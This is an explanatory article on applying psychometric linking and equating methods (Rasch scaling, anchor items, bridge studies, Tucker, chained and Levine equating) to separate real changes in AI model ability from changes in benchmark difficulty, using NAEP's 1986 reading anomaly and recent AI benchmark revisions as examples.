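# Telling real change in AI behaviour from changes in test difficulty

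## Why a change in score is not yet a change in the model

A benchmark is a set of tasks that developers and outside testers use to compare AI systems. The score is usually the percentage of tasks a system got right. Developers publish these scores with each new release, and readers take a rise from one year to the next as progress, but that is justified only if the test stayed equally hard, and the difficulty of benchmarks often changes. Exam boards have had the same problem for about a century. They cannot set last year's paper again, and this year's may be harder, but they still have to decide whether this year's candidates did better. Psychometrics, the field that grew up around such tests, has methods for this problem, and most of them carry over to AI.

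An item is one scored task, question or scenario. A round is one occasion of testing, with its own items, conditions and graders. The test-taker is whatever the tester is scoring, which can be a model, a model with its tools, or a person working with or without AI.

*AI Measurement Science* (Truong and Koyejo, 2025) distinguishes scoring from measuring. The height of the mercury in a thermometer is a score. It counts as a measurement of temperature because physicists know how heat makes mercury expand. A benchmark percentage is also a score, and to treat it as a measurement we need to know how the model and the test together produce it.

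### Ability minus difficulty

The simplest such account is the Rasch model, named after the Danish statistician Georg Rasch. It places test-takers and items on a single scale. A test-taker's position is its ability and an item's position is its difficulty. The chance of success, p, depends only on the gap between them:

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−(ability − difficulty)))

When a test-taker's ability equals an item's difficulty, the chance of success is 50%. The unit of the scale is the logit, the natural logarithm of the odds of success, ln(p/(1−p)). A test-taker whose ability is one logit above an item's difficulty passes it 73% of the time, and at three logits above, the pass rate is 95%. The formula also converts a success rate into logits. A 60% success rate means odds of 1.5 to 1, whose natural logarithm is 0.41, so the test-taker's ability is 0.41 logits above the item's difficulty.

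A score therefore measures only the gap between a model's ability and a test's difficulty. Suppose that model A scores 60% on test X, and a year later model B scores 60% on test Y. If all the items within each test are equally hard, A's ability is 0.41 logits above the difficulty of X, and B's is 0.41 logits above the difficulty of Y. If the two tests are equally hard, the models are equally able. But if Y is a full logit harder than X, B is a full logit better than A, and if Y is easier, B is worse. The scores are consistent with all three cases, and running more items from either test would not show which is correct.

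To separate a difference between the models from a difference between the tests, the tester also runs model A on test Y. It scores 45%, a logit of −0.20. Model A has not changed, so the drop from 0.41 means that Y is 0.61 logits harder than X. Model B scored the same on Y as A did on X, so B is 0.61 logits better than A. The scale has no natural zero, so we can set X's difficulty at zero, which puts A at 0.41, Y at 0.61 and B at 1.01 after rounding. Model B should then score about 73% on test X, which it has not taken.

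| | Test X (difficulty 0) | Test Y (difficulty 0.61) |
|---|---|---|
| Model A (ability 0.41) | 60% | 45% |
| Model B (ability 1.01) | 73%, predicted | 60% |

If A had scored 75% on Y instead, the same arithmetic would make Y 0.69 logits easier than X and B 0.69 logits worse than A, and B's predicted score on X would be about 43%. Both published scores would be 60% in either case.

The extra run relies on a property that Truong and Koyejo set out formally. When two test-takers face the same item, the item's difficulty cancels from the ratio of their odds. On Y, model B's odds are 1.5 and model A's are 0.82, a ratio of about 1.8, and the formula gives that ratio on any item. Likewise, when one test-taker faces two items, its ability cancels and only the difference in difficulty remains. Either cancellation requires something that appears in both rounds, which here is model A.

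Estimating difficulty from the failure rate does not solve this problem, because the rate depends on both the item's difficulty and the ability of the models that took it. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) uses the classical index of this kind, the average proportion of the maximum score that a pool of models earns on an item. It notes that differences between the pools could confound a comparison of two benchmarks, since the same item looks easier when the models in the pool are stronger.

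### How difficulty moves

With AI benchmarks, difficulty can move even when the test keeps its name.

Benchmark maintainers replace and repair test items. Version 4.0 of Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of tasks that an AI agent carries out in a computer terminal, dropped eight tasks, two of them because the newest models always solved them, and fixed nineteen others. It also set an eight-hour limit for every task. Dropping solved tasks lowers scores, while repairs and longer limits tend to raise them, so the net effect is hard to predict. The maintainers raise the first digit of the version number whenever earlier results need a fresh run. Not every benchmark is as open about its changes. Epoch AI, a research group, reviewed OSWorld, a test of everyday computer use, and found that a July 2025 update had changed most of the task instructions and that about 10% had changed again since. Epoch warns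 that where the old errors made tasks needlessly hard, correcting them will look like improvement in the models.

Different testers may also edit the same benchmark differently. WebVoyager gives agents tasks to complete on real websites, and some of these tasks no longer work. According to *Emergence WebVoyager* (2026), one evaluator excluded 55 tasks as impossible, although many were only difficult, and another changed a request for a five-star cookie recipe to accept 4.5 stars.

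Test items leak into training data, which makes the test easier for newer models while its text stays the same. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives this as one of two reasons for abandoning a standard coding benchmark.

A score can change because the software or web environment changes. In *EverydayBench*, Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026) had agents do 77 everyday jobs, such as shopping comparisons and trip plans, and checked the agents' claims against the live pages they cited. When they rescored one stored set of outputs, the mean score fell from 68.98% to 63.01% after 20 days and to 61.42% after 30, as prices and availability on the web changed.

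Graders' standards can change. On Chatbot Arena, a public website, visitors compare answers from two anonymous models and can vote that both are bad. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) analyses about 1.26 million votes cast from May 2023 to August 2024, all on pairs of models whose versions never changed. In the fourteen pairs that voters judged often in both years, the share of "both are bad" votes rose from 15.5% to 23.3%. The result across the whole platform resembles the 60%/60% example. A typical model from August 2024 would be expected to score about 78% against one from May 2023, but voters had also become harder to please, so the overall share of "both are bad" votes barely changed, from 19.4% at the start to 20.6% at the end.

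A model's score can change when the prompt is reworded. *The Wording Effect* (2026) rewrote benchmark questions without altering their meaning and found that some of a model's answers went from right to wrong and others from wrong to right, so a new wording is not reliably harder or easier.

A score can also change because the tools or the computing budget changed. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page warns that Epoch significantly upgraded its scaffold, the software through which a model acts on the task, in February 2026. Memory and processor limits matter too. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* says that agents with different budgets "aren't taking the same test". Anthropic engineers ran one Claude model on the same Terminal-Bench 2.0 tasks under six resource settings, and the model scored 6 percentage points higher under the most generous setting than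 under the strictest. Up to about three times the recommended resources, the increase mainly prevented crashes, and the score stayed within noise. Beyond that, the agent could install large software packages and run heavy test suites, and it solved tasks it had not solved before.

Chen and colleagues point out that the questions people ask change as they learn what AI can do. A company that tracks how often its staff accept an AI assistant's work could see a flat rate for years, even as the assistant improved, if the staff kept giving it harder jobs.

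Tools and budgets don't clearly belong in this list. A better scaffold makes the items easier if the test-taker is defined as the bare model, but it changes the test-taker if the definition includes the scaffold. Either definition works, but the tester has to choose one before comparing rounds and keep to it. Otherwise the same upgrade can count as progress in one report and as an easier test in the next.

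### Floors and ceilings

Even when difficulty is fixed, equal gains in ability do not produce equal gains in score. Under the Rasch formula, one extra logit of ability raises a test-taker's score from 50% to 73%, but from 90% only to 96%, and from 98% to a little over 99%. This flattening at the top is called the ceiling effect. The floor effect is the same flattening at the bottom, where one extra logit raises a 2% score to about 5%. The formula gives no finite ability estimate for a score of exactly 100%, because the test-taker's ability could be any distance above the difficulty of the items.

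Precision is also lower in the same places. An item gives the most information about ability when its difficulty matches the test-taker's ability. Under the Rasch formula, that information is proportional to p(1−p), where p is the probability of a correct answer. At a 95% success rate it is about a fifth of what it is at 50%, so a tester needs roughly five times as many items to estimate ability with the same precision. In *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking*, Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues (2025) simulated a model whose ability rose steadily during training. They found that the most informative items in HellaSwag, a commonsense test, were very easy at the start and very difficult by the end.

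The practical floor and ceiling of a test are not always 0% and 100%. Guessing earns about 25% on a multiple-choice test with four options, and broken items lower the ceiling. OpenAI's engineers audited 138 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified that its o3 model had not solved consistently, and found that 59.4% of those had flaws that made them extremely difficult or impossible even for the most capable solver. These flawed tasks make up about 16% of the whole benchmark, which suggests a ceiling near 84% for a model with no inside knowledge of the tasks. The best published score had risen from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and a slowdown so close to that ceiling is weak evidence that the models were improving more slowly.

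Flawed items can also raise scores. In OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, reviewers estimated that about 30% of the tasks in a successor benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, were broken. The best pass rate had nonetheless risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. The broken tasks don't cap scores at about 70%, because some had tests so loose that incomplete work passed.

A test can be insensitive in the middle of its range as well. Take a test-taker at ability 0. If every item has difficulty 0, a gain of one logit raises its score from 50% to 73%. If half the items have difficulty −2 and half +2, the same gain raises its score from 50% to only 61%. *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2026) considers a more extreme case, in which a model improves only within one range of difficulty. If the benchmark has no items in that range,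 the score may not show the improvement, however often the tester repeats the run. The Rasch formula rules out such gains because it assumes that a rise in ability multiplies the odds of success on every item by the same factor. That assumption needs checking, since real models may not fit it.

### Three separate claims

People who say "the new model is better" are usually claiming that the model changed, that it changed by a certain amount, and that it changed for a certain reason. These claims need different evidence, and a tester can establish one without the others.

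To show that the test-taker changed, one has to rule out both a shift in difficulty and chance. In the worked example both models took test Y, so its difficulty cannot explain the gap between 45% and 60%, but chance could. If Y has 100 items, the standard error of that 15-point gap is about 7 points, so the gap is reasonable but not overwhelming evidence of a change. AI agents add more noise because the same agent behaves differently from one run to the next. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, collected 60,000 attempts at SWE-bench Verified tasks and found that an agent's single-run score varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points depending on which run they picked. If two agents are run only once each, a rise of two or three points from one to the other may therefore be due to chance.

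The measured amount of change depends on the scale and the testing budget. Model B's gain is 15 points on test Y and 13 on test X, and the gains are both 0.61 logits only because the Rasch formula makes them equal. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) estimates how long a cybersecurity task, in skilled human time, a model can complete with 80% reliability. In AISI's *More compute, more capability*, one recent model's figure rose from around 40 minutes to around 4 hours when the testers let it process 50 million tokens (the chunks of text a model reads and writes) per task instead of 2.5 million. Newer models gained more from the larger budget than older ones did, so the trend across a year of releases was about 60% steeper with that budget. The models improved on either budget, but the measured rate of improvement depended partly on which budget the testers chose.

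The 0.61 could be the result of model B having better training, a larger computing budget than A, or access to test Y's answers beforehand. Running A again with B's tools and budget would test the budget explanation. If B did much worse on newly written items of the same difficulty, that would suggest it had seen the answers.

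## Choose what stays the same between rounds

In the worked example, the tester could compare models A and B only because A also took test Y. Running A again is one way to link two rounds, which means putting their results on one scale. The tester can also repeat items, assign test-takers to the tests at random, or use a measure of difficulty that does not come from the scores. Each design relies on something staying constant, and fails if that thing changes without the tester noticing. An item or test-taker used in both rounds to link them is called an anchor.

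### Repeated items and random groups

The most familiar design reuses some or all of the first round's items in the second. This works only if those items are as hard as before for a test-taker of the same ability. Suppose model A took test X and is no longer available, but test Y, which model B takes, includes a block of items from X. A scored 60% on that block and B scores 73%, so B is about 0.6 logits better. If the block had leaked into B's training data and B scored 85% on it, the leak would make B seem 1.33 logits better than A. If B got 60% of the new items right, the leak would also make those items seem 1.33 logits harder than the old ones, instead of about 0.6.

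Testers usually protect repeated items by keeping them secret, but the supply shrinks over time. The National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP), which has tested national samples of young Americans since 1969, published some of its items after each assessment. It released roughly half of the 1972–73 mathematics items and reused the other half in 1977–78, then released about a third of the 1977–78 test too (Haertel, 2016, *Future of NAEP Long-Term Trend Assessments*). By the early 1980s, the shrinking stock of old items that were still secret was one of the main reasons for a redesign. Publication also seems to have made items easier, since scores in the 1970s were higher on released items (Stedman, 2009, *The NAEP Long-Term Trend Assessment*).

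The redesigned NAEP made heavy use of random assignment. Haertel describes how staff assembled the items into many booklets and stacked them in rotation, so that pupils in the same room received different ones. Each booklet went to nearly the same number and kind of pupils. If two such groups score differently on two sets of items, the sets differ in difficulty, because the groups differ in ability only by chance. No pupil has to take both sets, so practice on one cannot help with the other.

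The cost is sampling error. If 200 people each do one item from test X, another 200 each do one from test Y, and the groups score 60% and 45%, then Y is 0.61 logits harder, with a standard error of about 0.2. (This treats everyone as equally able.)

Testers rarely need random assignment for a model on its own, because the same model can take both tests. Random assignment is more useful for testing people who work with AI, because they remember tasks they have already done, and for live work that arrives only once. For example, a company can send each incoming request at random to its old or new assistant. Only chance can then give one assistant harder requests, so the company can compare the two without estimating how hard the requests were.

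### Running an old model again

Using the same test-taker for both tests assumes that its ability hasn't changed between them. Pupils learn from the first test and keep learning after it. A stored AI model can come close to meeting the assumption because its weights, the numbers set during training, don't change when it answers questions. It can take a test written two years later without having learned anything from the first, provided the tester switches off any memory feature that carries notes between sessions. A model kept for this purpose is a reference model. METR, an independent evaluator, re-runs older models when it revises its tasks. The company that hosts the reference model may also keep the questions and train a later model on them. This doesn't change the reference model, but it makes the questions unreliable for testing the later one.

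A tester who has a reference model available can find out whether the new model is better by giving both models freshly written items in the same week, with the same graders. The tester needs the old test only to extend an existing trend.

Models can also answer far more items than pupils can. In *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation*, Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) used more than 3,000 models' answers to five benchmarks, one of which has 5,600 items. They divided each benchmark into subsets of at least 100 items and estimated the difficulties in each subset separately, so each had its own scale. Because every model had answered every item, they could use the models as common test-takers to put the subsets on one scale. This was easier than linking two rounds, since all the answers came from one public leaderboard.

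A reference model can become unavailable between rounds, because companies retire models from their services and outside testers usually don't have the weights. A model that anyone can download is a safer reference, even if it is weaker than the models the tester cares about. When a company announces that it will retire a reference model, the tester can still run that model on draft items for the next round before then.

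An old model may also fail every new item. Suppose model A, at ability 0.41, scores 0 out of 100 on a much harder test Z. Its true success rate could be anything up to about 3%, so Z is at least 3.9 logits harder than X, with no upper limit. If a new model scores 60% on Z, its gain over A is also at least 3.9 logits, again with no upper limit. A chain of intermediate models solves this if each model scores well away from 0% and 100% on two neighbouring tests. Errors add up along the chain, so three links with a standard error of 0.2 logits each give a total standard error of about 0.35 logits.

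The tester must also keep the old model's tools and settings the same. If the scaffold A used on test X no longer works, and a newer one raises A's score on test Y from 45% to 55%, Y will look only 0.2 logits harder than X instead of 0.61. Changing the prompts, token budget or grader can cause the same error.

### Difficulty from outside the scores

Sometimes no item or test-taker can appear in both rounds. The tester then needs other evidence of how hard the items are, most commonly the time a skilled person takes to complete them. This assumes that an hour-long task in the new round is as hard for a model as an hour-long task in the old one, which is doubtful if the kind of task has changed. A task with many routine steps and a task that depends on one difficult idea may both take a person an hour but differ greatly in difficulty for a model. Long tasks can also be hard just because errors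 accumulate. A model that gets a simple sum right 95% of the time will get ten in a row right only about 60% of the time.

Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025), in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, rate what each test item demands. They wrote rubrics for 18 scales, such as logical reasoning, knowledge of natural science and modelling other minds. Each rubric runs from 0 (the item makes no such demand) to 5 or more, with three example items for every level. One scale, "volume", rises with the logarithm of the time a competent person needs, so that length is rated separately from the other demands. They also scored how hard each answer is to guess. They used OpenAI's GPT-4o to apply the rubrics to 16,108 items from 20 benchmarks.

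A model's ability on one scale is the level at which its success rate crosses 50%. It is estimated by keeping only the items on which no other demand is rated higher than the one being measured, plotting the success rate at each level, and fitting an S-shaped curve. For Llama-3.1-405B-Instruct, a Meta model, 3,785 items remained on the science-knowledge scale, with an average accuracy of 62% and an ability of 4.3. Adding hundreds of copies of the level-5 items would push accuracy below 40%, but the success rate at each level would stay the same, and so would the ability. The estimate uses only that model's answers, so in principle two rounds could be placed on one scale without sharing any items or models.

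How much to trust such a link depends on the ratings. Five human raters agreed fairly well with one another (0.83 on average, on an index where 1 is perfect agreement), and GPT-4o's agreement with their consensus averaged 0.86. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that the levels have no ground truth. Better evidence is that success predictions based on the ratings beat the alternatives they tried, most clearly on unfamiliar tasks and benchmarks. The ratings evidently contain real information about difficulty. *Scales++* (2025), by other researchers, uses 16 of the scales to choose small subsets of benchmark items.

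A level-4 item in 2026 may still not be as hard as a level-4 item in 2024. The levels are coarse, so if the new items sit near the top of each level and the old ones near the bottom, the ratings will not show the difference. An item that leaks becomes easier, but its rating stays the same. One scale rates how unlikely an item is to have appeared elsewhere, but it cannot show whether a particular model has seen it. Better annotators will come along, but a tester who switches to one for the second round changes how difficulty is measured. The annotator is itself a model, and the same one should rate both sets, so the tester has to keep it too.

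### The 1986 reading results

NAEP had tracked reading at ages 9, 13 and 17 since 1971, but it had trouble linking its 1986 results to earlier rounds. Several things changed at once that year. *The 1986 NAEP Design* (Messick, 1985) lists a new definition of each age group, a single testing period in the spring instead of three during the school year, and coverage of four subjects. The 1984 round had covered only reading and writing, so the reading questions reused from 1984 appeared in a different context. Pupils also answered more questions about their background and took the test 22 days earlier than in 1984.

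Reading scores fell steeply at ages 9 and 17. The 17-year-olds' drop over two years was equal to about two years of normal growth. Yet *The NAEP 1985-86 Reading Anomaly* (Beaton, Ferris and colleagues, 1988) reports that the 13-year-olds had improved slightly. NAEP's director, Archie Lapointe, called the drops "unbelievable" in *Drop in Scores On Reading Test Baffles Experts* (Rothman, 1988). Scores in the other subjects looked normal, and neither test publishers nor state officials had seen a similar fall in reading.

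NAEP held back the results and looked for a cause. It considered whether the Challenger shuttle explosion, which happened on a day of testing, had upset the pupils. Beaton and colleagues ruled out mistakes in sampling, scaling and quality control, but not the changes in procedure. They could not estimate the effect of those changes because no comparable group of pupils had taken the 1984 version in 1986.

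The US Education Department appointed a panel of 15 experts, led by Edward Haertel of Stanford University. Rothman (1988), in *NAEP's 'Anomaly' Blamed on Changes In Test's Design*, reports that most of them blamed the test's design and administration. The gap between weak and strong readers was much wider in 1986, and the panel suggested that the earlier date and the extra questions had mainly hurt the weaker readers. It also thought the 1984 scores might have been too high. Stiffer graduation requirements may have led more 17-year-olds to drop out, which would have raised the average of those who stayed.

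One member, Jeanne Chall, who directed Harvard's reading laboratory, disagreed and argued that the declines were real and came from changes in teaching. Schools had moved away from phonics, which teaches children to connect letters with sounds, and she thought this might have harmed low-achieving nine-year-olds. Haertel answered that curricula do not change that fast. But Chall's explanation also fits the wider gap between weak and strong readers, so the 1984 and 1986 scores could not settle the dispute.

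NAEP began a bridge study, which gives the old and new versions of a test side by side. In 1988 it gave both the 1984 and the 1986 tests to samples of pupils. As an invented example, suppose the average was 290 on the old test in 1984 and 280 on the new test in 1986. If similar groups in 1988 score 290 on the old test and 283 on the new one, the new version lowers scores by 7 points. Adding those points back raises the 1986 average to 287, so the change of test explains 7 points of the 10-point drop, and a change in pupils' performance explains the other 3. This assumes that the new version lowered scores by as much in 1986 as it did in 1988.

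The analysis appeared as *The Effect of Changes in the National Assessment* (Zwick, Beaton and colleagues, 1990). *'Anomaly' in 1986 Reading Results Is Reconfirmed* (Rothman, 1990) reports its finding that reading had declined slightly at all three ages by 1986 and returned to its 1984 level by 1988. The new context of the old questions probably caused the large falls. The recovery also counts against Chall's explanation, since the effects of poorer teaching would hardly have vanished in two years. Nobody fully understood the small dip that remained, and NAEP again left 1986 out of its published trend. Zwick and colleagues concluded, "When measuring change, do not change the measure."

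NAEP now treats an item's difficulty as dependent on the context in which it appears. According to its technical page on *Context Effects*, NAEP keeps items together in fixed blocks and, whenever it can, links assessments through random samples of one population rather than through repeated items. An AI tester who combines items from separate sessions into one long session makes the same kind of change that NAEP made in 1986.

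### When the measure has to change

AI testers cannot follow that lesson literally for long, because benchmarks saturate, meaning that the best models reach the top of the scale. School tests also go out of date, though more slowly, because what schools teach changes. *NAEP Framework and Trend Considerations* (2022) describes a "fundamental tension" between keeping a test up to date and keeping its results comparable.

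NAEP has run both a long-term trend test, which has kept to objectives from around 1980, and a main test, which follows the curriculum. In *NAEP Trends*, Beaton and Chromy (2010) found that, on a common scale, elementary mathematics scores rose by 1.48 points a year from 1990 on the main test and by 0.78 on the long-term test. The two tests also differ in whom they sample and when, so the content may not account for the whole gap. In reading, the trends did not differ significantly. But in elementary mathematics, someone relying on the main test alone would have reported about twice the rate of progress as someone relying on the long-term test. Separate tests of a subject often disagree in this way. Reardon, Ho and Min (2026) cite a comparison across 26 states in which scores on the states' own tests rose 0.08 standard deviations more than NAEP scores between 2003 and 2005.

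*Measuring Change in a Changing World* (Ho, 2022) argues that NAEP should change its test gradually and pay for stronger bridges when the changes are large. A bronze bridge puts a few old items into the new test. A silver bridge gives both full tests at the second date, and a gold bridge gives both at both dates. A gold bridge can show whether the difference between the tests has changed, whereas the invented 1988 example had to assume it had not. A school system must plan a gold bridge before the first date, but an AI tester who has kept the old model and the old test can build one afterwards by running both models on both tests.

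In the worked example, this means giving model B test X, on which it should score about 73%. Suppose it scores 80%. Then Y is 0.98 logits harder than X for B but only 0.61 logits harder for A, and B's gain over A is 0.98 logits on X but 0.61 on Y. If chance can't explain the difference, either B was exposed to some of X beforehand or the two tests measure partly different abilities, in which case no single number describes the gain. When a bridge fails, Ho suggests reporting the two trends side by side or combining them with published weights, much as a consumer price index combines goods whose prices move differently.

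Ho also drops the requirement that today's scores be strictly comparable with those of the first year. He asks only that they be comparable within a moving window of four to eight years, as items enter, serve as anchors for a while, and retire. The window for AI models would have to be much shorter because they change so quickly. I think the 1990 lesson for AI is that a tester may replace the measure, but only after running the old and new versions together. Zwick and colleagues themselves allowed new items, provided that NAEP used them in two consecutive assessments before relying on them for long-range trends.

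Testers should build the new test while the best current models still miss some items on the old one, so that the same models can get useful scores on both. If the new test is four logits harder than the old one, a model with ability halfway between the two difficulties scores about 88% on the old test and 12% on the new. With plenty of items, those scores are enough to link the tests. If testers wait until every current model solves the old test, they can link the tests only through older models, which may score zero on the new one.

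The table shows which design I would choose for testing a model. In tests of people who work with AI, random assignment replaces rerunning an old model.

| Old items | Old model | Ability gap | Design |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secret | Available | Small | Run both models on both tests |
| Secret | Available | Large | Run both models, and link the tests through a chain of intermediate models |
| Secret | Gone | Small | Repeat a block of old items in the same order and conditions |
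| Secret | Gone | Large | Repeat the hardest old items, and run other stored models that took the old test |
| Public | Available | Small | Write fresh items and run both models on them |
| Public | Available | Large | Write fresh items from easy to hard, and run both models and some intermediate ones |
| Public | Gone | Small | Find a stored model that took the old test before its items became public, and run it with the new model on fresh items |
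| Public | Gone | Large | Rate or time both sets of items in the same way, and treat the size of the gain as a rough estimate |

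## Equate the scores of two versions of a test

Once a panel of reference models has taken both versions of a test, the tester needs a rule for converting scores on one version to scores on the other. The standard rules date from the early 1920s and use only total scores. This suits AI testing because developers often publish a total and nothing about individual items.

### Converting a total score

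Suppose the panel averages 60 on the old version, with a standard deviation (the usual measure of spread) of 10. On the new version it averages 54, with a standard deviation of 12. A new model takes only the new version and scores 66. The simplest rule, mean equating, treats the new version as 6 points harder for everyone:

old = new − 54 + 60

The new model's 66 becomes 72. Linear equating also adjusts for spread, by matching scores that lie the same number of standard deviations from the panel's average:

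old = 60 + (10/12)(new − 54)

A score of 66 on the new version is 12 points, or one standard deviation, above the panel's average. The equivalent score on the old version is 70, which is one standard deviation above the panel's average on that version. Under this rule, the new version is 4 points harder for a model that scores 66 on it, but 8 points harder for a model that scores 42.

Equipercentile equating matches ranks. If F(new) is the share of the group at or below a given score on the new version, and G is the same function for the old version, then

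old = G⁻¹(F(new))

*An NCME Instructional Module on Traditional Equating Methodology* (Kolen, 1988) applies this to two versions of a 40-item mathematics test from the ACT, an American college admissions exam. More than 3,000 people took one version or the other. About 70% of those who took the second version scored 25 or below, and about 70% of those who took the first scored 23 or below, so a 25 on the second is equivalent to a 23 on the first. Linear equating gave similar results in the middle of the score range but different ones at the extremes.

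Mean and linear equating agree if the two standard deviations are equal, and linear and equipercentile equating agree if the two distributions have the same shape. Shapes usually differ when one version has a ceiling, because the best models bunch together on that version and spread out on the other. Linear equating can't account for this difference in shape, and it can also produce scores outside the scale. In the example, a perfect 100 on the old version would convert to 102 on the new. But equipercentile equating needs a large group. Ten models give only ten ranks and no data between them, so a small panel usually has to use linear equating. With three or four models, even the standard deviations are too rough to use, and mean equating is safer.

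Mean and linear equating can give very different results. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, at which the model is estimated to succeed half the time. When METR (2026) revised its tasks, it published time horizons on both versions for seven models. Because the horizons ranged from a few minutes to about five hours, it makes sense to average their logarithms. Converted back to minutes, the average was 50 on the old version and 49 on the new, so mean equating would leave every horizon almost unchanged. But the spread of the logarithms was 27% wider on the new version, so linear equating turns an old horizon of 10 minutes into about 6, and an old horizon of 100 minutes into about 116.

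The units also affect whether a plain shift is enough. *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (Costa, 2026) compared six models' scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, with their scores on its harder successor, MMLU-Pro. A slope of 1 between the two sets of scores would mean a plain shift. The slope was 1.31 in percentages but 0.98 in logits. With only six models, the logit slope could plausibly lie between 0.79 and 1.16.

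Costa fitted these slopes by regression, which is fine for diagnosis but not for converting scores. A regression line best predicts one score from another, but it pulls every prediction towards the average. If the panel's scores on the two versions correlate at 0.9, regression converts the new model's 66 to 69, and regression in the other direction converts that 69 to 63.7. Linear equating converts 66 to 70, and converts 70 back to 66.

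*Equating Test Scores (without IRT)* (Livingston, 2004) explains these methods with almost no mathematics, and the *equate Package Vignette* shows how to run them in the statistical language R.

### When different groups take the two versions

Often no model has taken both versions. Last year's models took the old one, this year's took the new one, and only some items appear in both. The tester then has to estimate how the older models would have scored on the new version and how the newer models would have scored on the old one.

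Kolen gives a hypothetical case in which two versions of a test have 100 items each, 20 of them shared. The first group averages 72 on the old version and 13 on the shared items. The second group averages 77 on the new version and 15 on the shared items, so it is the better group. The new version is harder if the second group would lead by more than 5 points when both groups took the same full test, and easier if it would lead by less. Its lead of 2 points out of 20 on the shared items suggests a lead of 10 out of 100, which would make the new version harder. Kolen warns that this calculation is too simple and that a proper method might even reverse the answer.

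The three usual linear methods all multiply the two-point lead on the shared items by some rate. They use different rates because they rest on different assumptions about the missing scores:

- The Tucker method assumes that test-takers with the same score on the shared items would average the same on a full version, whichever group they belong to.
- The chained method converts the new version to the shared items using the second group, then the shared items to the old version using the first group. It assumes that each conversion would come out the same in the other group.
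- The Levine method works with true scores, meaning scores free of measurement error. It assumes that true scores on the shared items and on each full version correlate perfectly, and that the line relating them is the same in both groups.

Suppose that in both groups the standard deviation is 9 on a full version and 3 on the shared items. Suppose also that reliability, the share of the variation in scores that reflects real differences between test-takers, is 0.9 for a full version and 0.5 for the shared items, and that scores on the two have a correlation of 0.67.

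| Method | Points on a full version per point on the shared items | Second group's lead | New version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tucker | 0.67 × 9/3 = 2 | 4 points | 1 point easier |
| Chained | 9/3 = 3 | 6 points | 1 point harder |
| Levine | √(0.9/0.5) × 9/3 = 4 | 8 points | 3 points harder |

The two methods give different results because scores on the shared items partly reflect luck. An older model that gets 15 of them right was probably a little lucky, because 15 is above its group's average, whereas 15 is exactly average for a newer model. The newer model would therefore probably do better on a full version. This contradicts the Tucker assumption, so the Tucker method tends to understate the gap between groups. The Levine method corrects for luck, but the correction depends on accurate reliability estimates and on the shared items measuring exactly what the full versions do.

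The methods' estimates differ in proportion to the gap between the groups on the shared items. The highest and lowest estimates in the table would be 0.4 points apart if the second group led by 0.2 points on those items, and 10 points apart if it led by 5. *Scaling, Equating, and Linking* (Moses, 2025) reports that Tucker-type methods have less error overall when the groups are similar, and that chained methods do better when they are not. The Levine method has also done well with very different groups in some studies. Models released a year apart are usually very different groups, so a tester choosing a method should be wary of the Tucker method.

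The shared items also have to resemble the whole test. In another of Kolen's examples, one group gets 70% on one kind of item and 80% on another, and a second group does the reverse. On a test with equal numbers of each kind, both groups score 75%. But if three quarters of the shared items are of the first kind, the groups score 72.5% and 77.5% on them, so the second group wrongly looks better. The usual advice, which Moses repeats, is to share at least 20 items or 20% of the test.

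### When a link counts as equating

All these formulas will produce a number for any two tests, even unrelated ones. Two versions are equated only if a score on one can replace a score on the other for any purpose. Moses lists six conditions for this. The two versions must measure the same thing, under the same conditions, with equally high reliability. The conversion must be symmetric, so that converting a score to the other version and back returns the original score. It must not matter to a test-taker which version it takes, and the conversion must be the same in every population.

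Revised AI benchmarks often fail the first condition. MMLU-Pro changed the questions, the answer options and the amount of reasoning required. METR's revision was milder. It added 73 tasks, removed 15 and updated 53, bringing the total to 228, but METR thinks the new tasks probably come from a slightly different distribution of difficulty. AI researchers also use "equating" more loosely than psychometricians do. Lin and Lin (2026), in *Balance of Benchmarks*, use "score equating" to mean placing 148 benchmarks with different content on one ability scale. Such a scale may help rank models, but a score on one benchmark cannot replace a score on another.

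Changing the grader also changes the test conditions, which is common when one AI model grades another. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) found that upgrading a grader to a newer version in the same family shifted essay scores by up to 13% of the scale. If the new grader is simply stricter, a set of 30 to 100 essays with human scores is enough to fix most of the correctable error. But a new grader may also rank the answers differently, which no equating formula can fix because they all preserve order. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) therefore recommends first trying a new grader on a fixed set of old answers. If all the scores have shifted by the same amount, the tester can adjust them. If the ranks have changed, the tester needs to regrade the old answers. If the grader can no longer tell good answers from bad, the tester should not use it.

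Reliability can differ even when the items are identical. *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (2026) tested models repeatedly through the API, which software uses, and through the chat interface, which people use. On WinoGrande, a commonsense test, one version of GPT-5.4 had a test–retest reliability of 95.9% through the API and 77.5% through the chat interface. METR's revision made its measurements more precise, which is an improvement but breaks the condition that both versions be equally reliable. The upper confidence limit for Claude Opus 4.5 was 4.4 times the estimate on the old tasks and 2.3 times on the new ones.

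According to *Invariant Thinking vs. Invariant Measurement*, equal reliability is more a convenience than a requirement, and the psychometrician Frederic Lord left it off his list. But the indifference condition seems to require it. Suppose a developer's model deserves a 60 and needs a 70 to pass. The model would almost never pass a version where chance moves scores by 3 points (one standard deviation), but it would pass about 16% of the time on one where chance moves them by 10, so the developer would choose the noisier version. Lord interpreted indifference so strictly that only identical or perfectly reliable versions would satisfy it, and he concluded that equating was either impossible or unnecessary. Testing organisations accept versions that come close to satisfying the condition.

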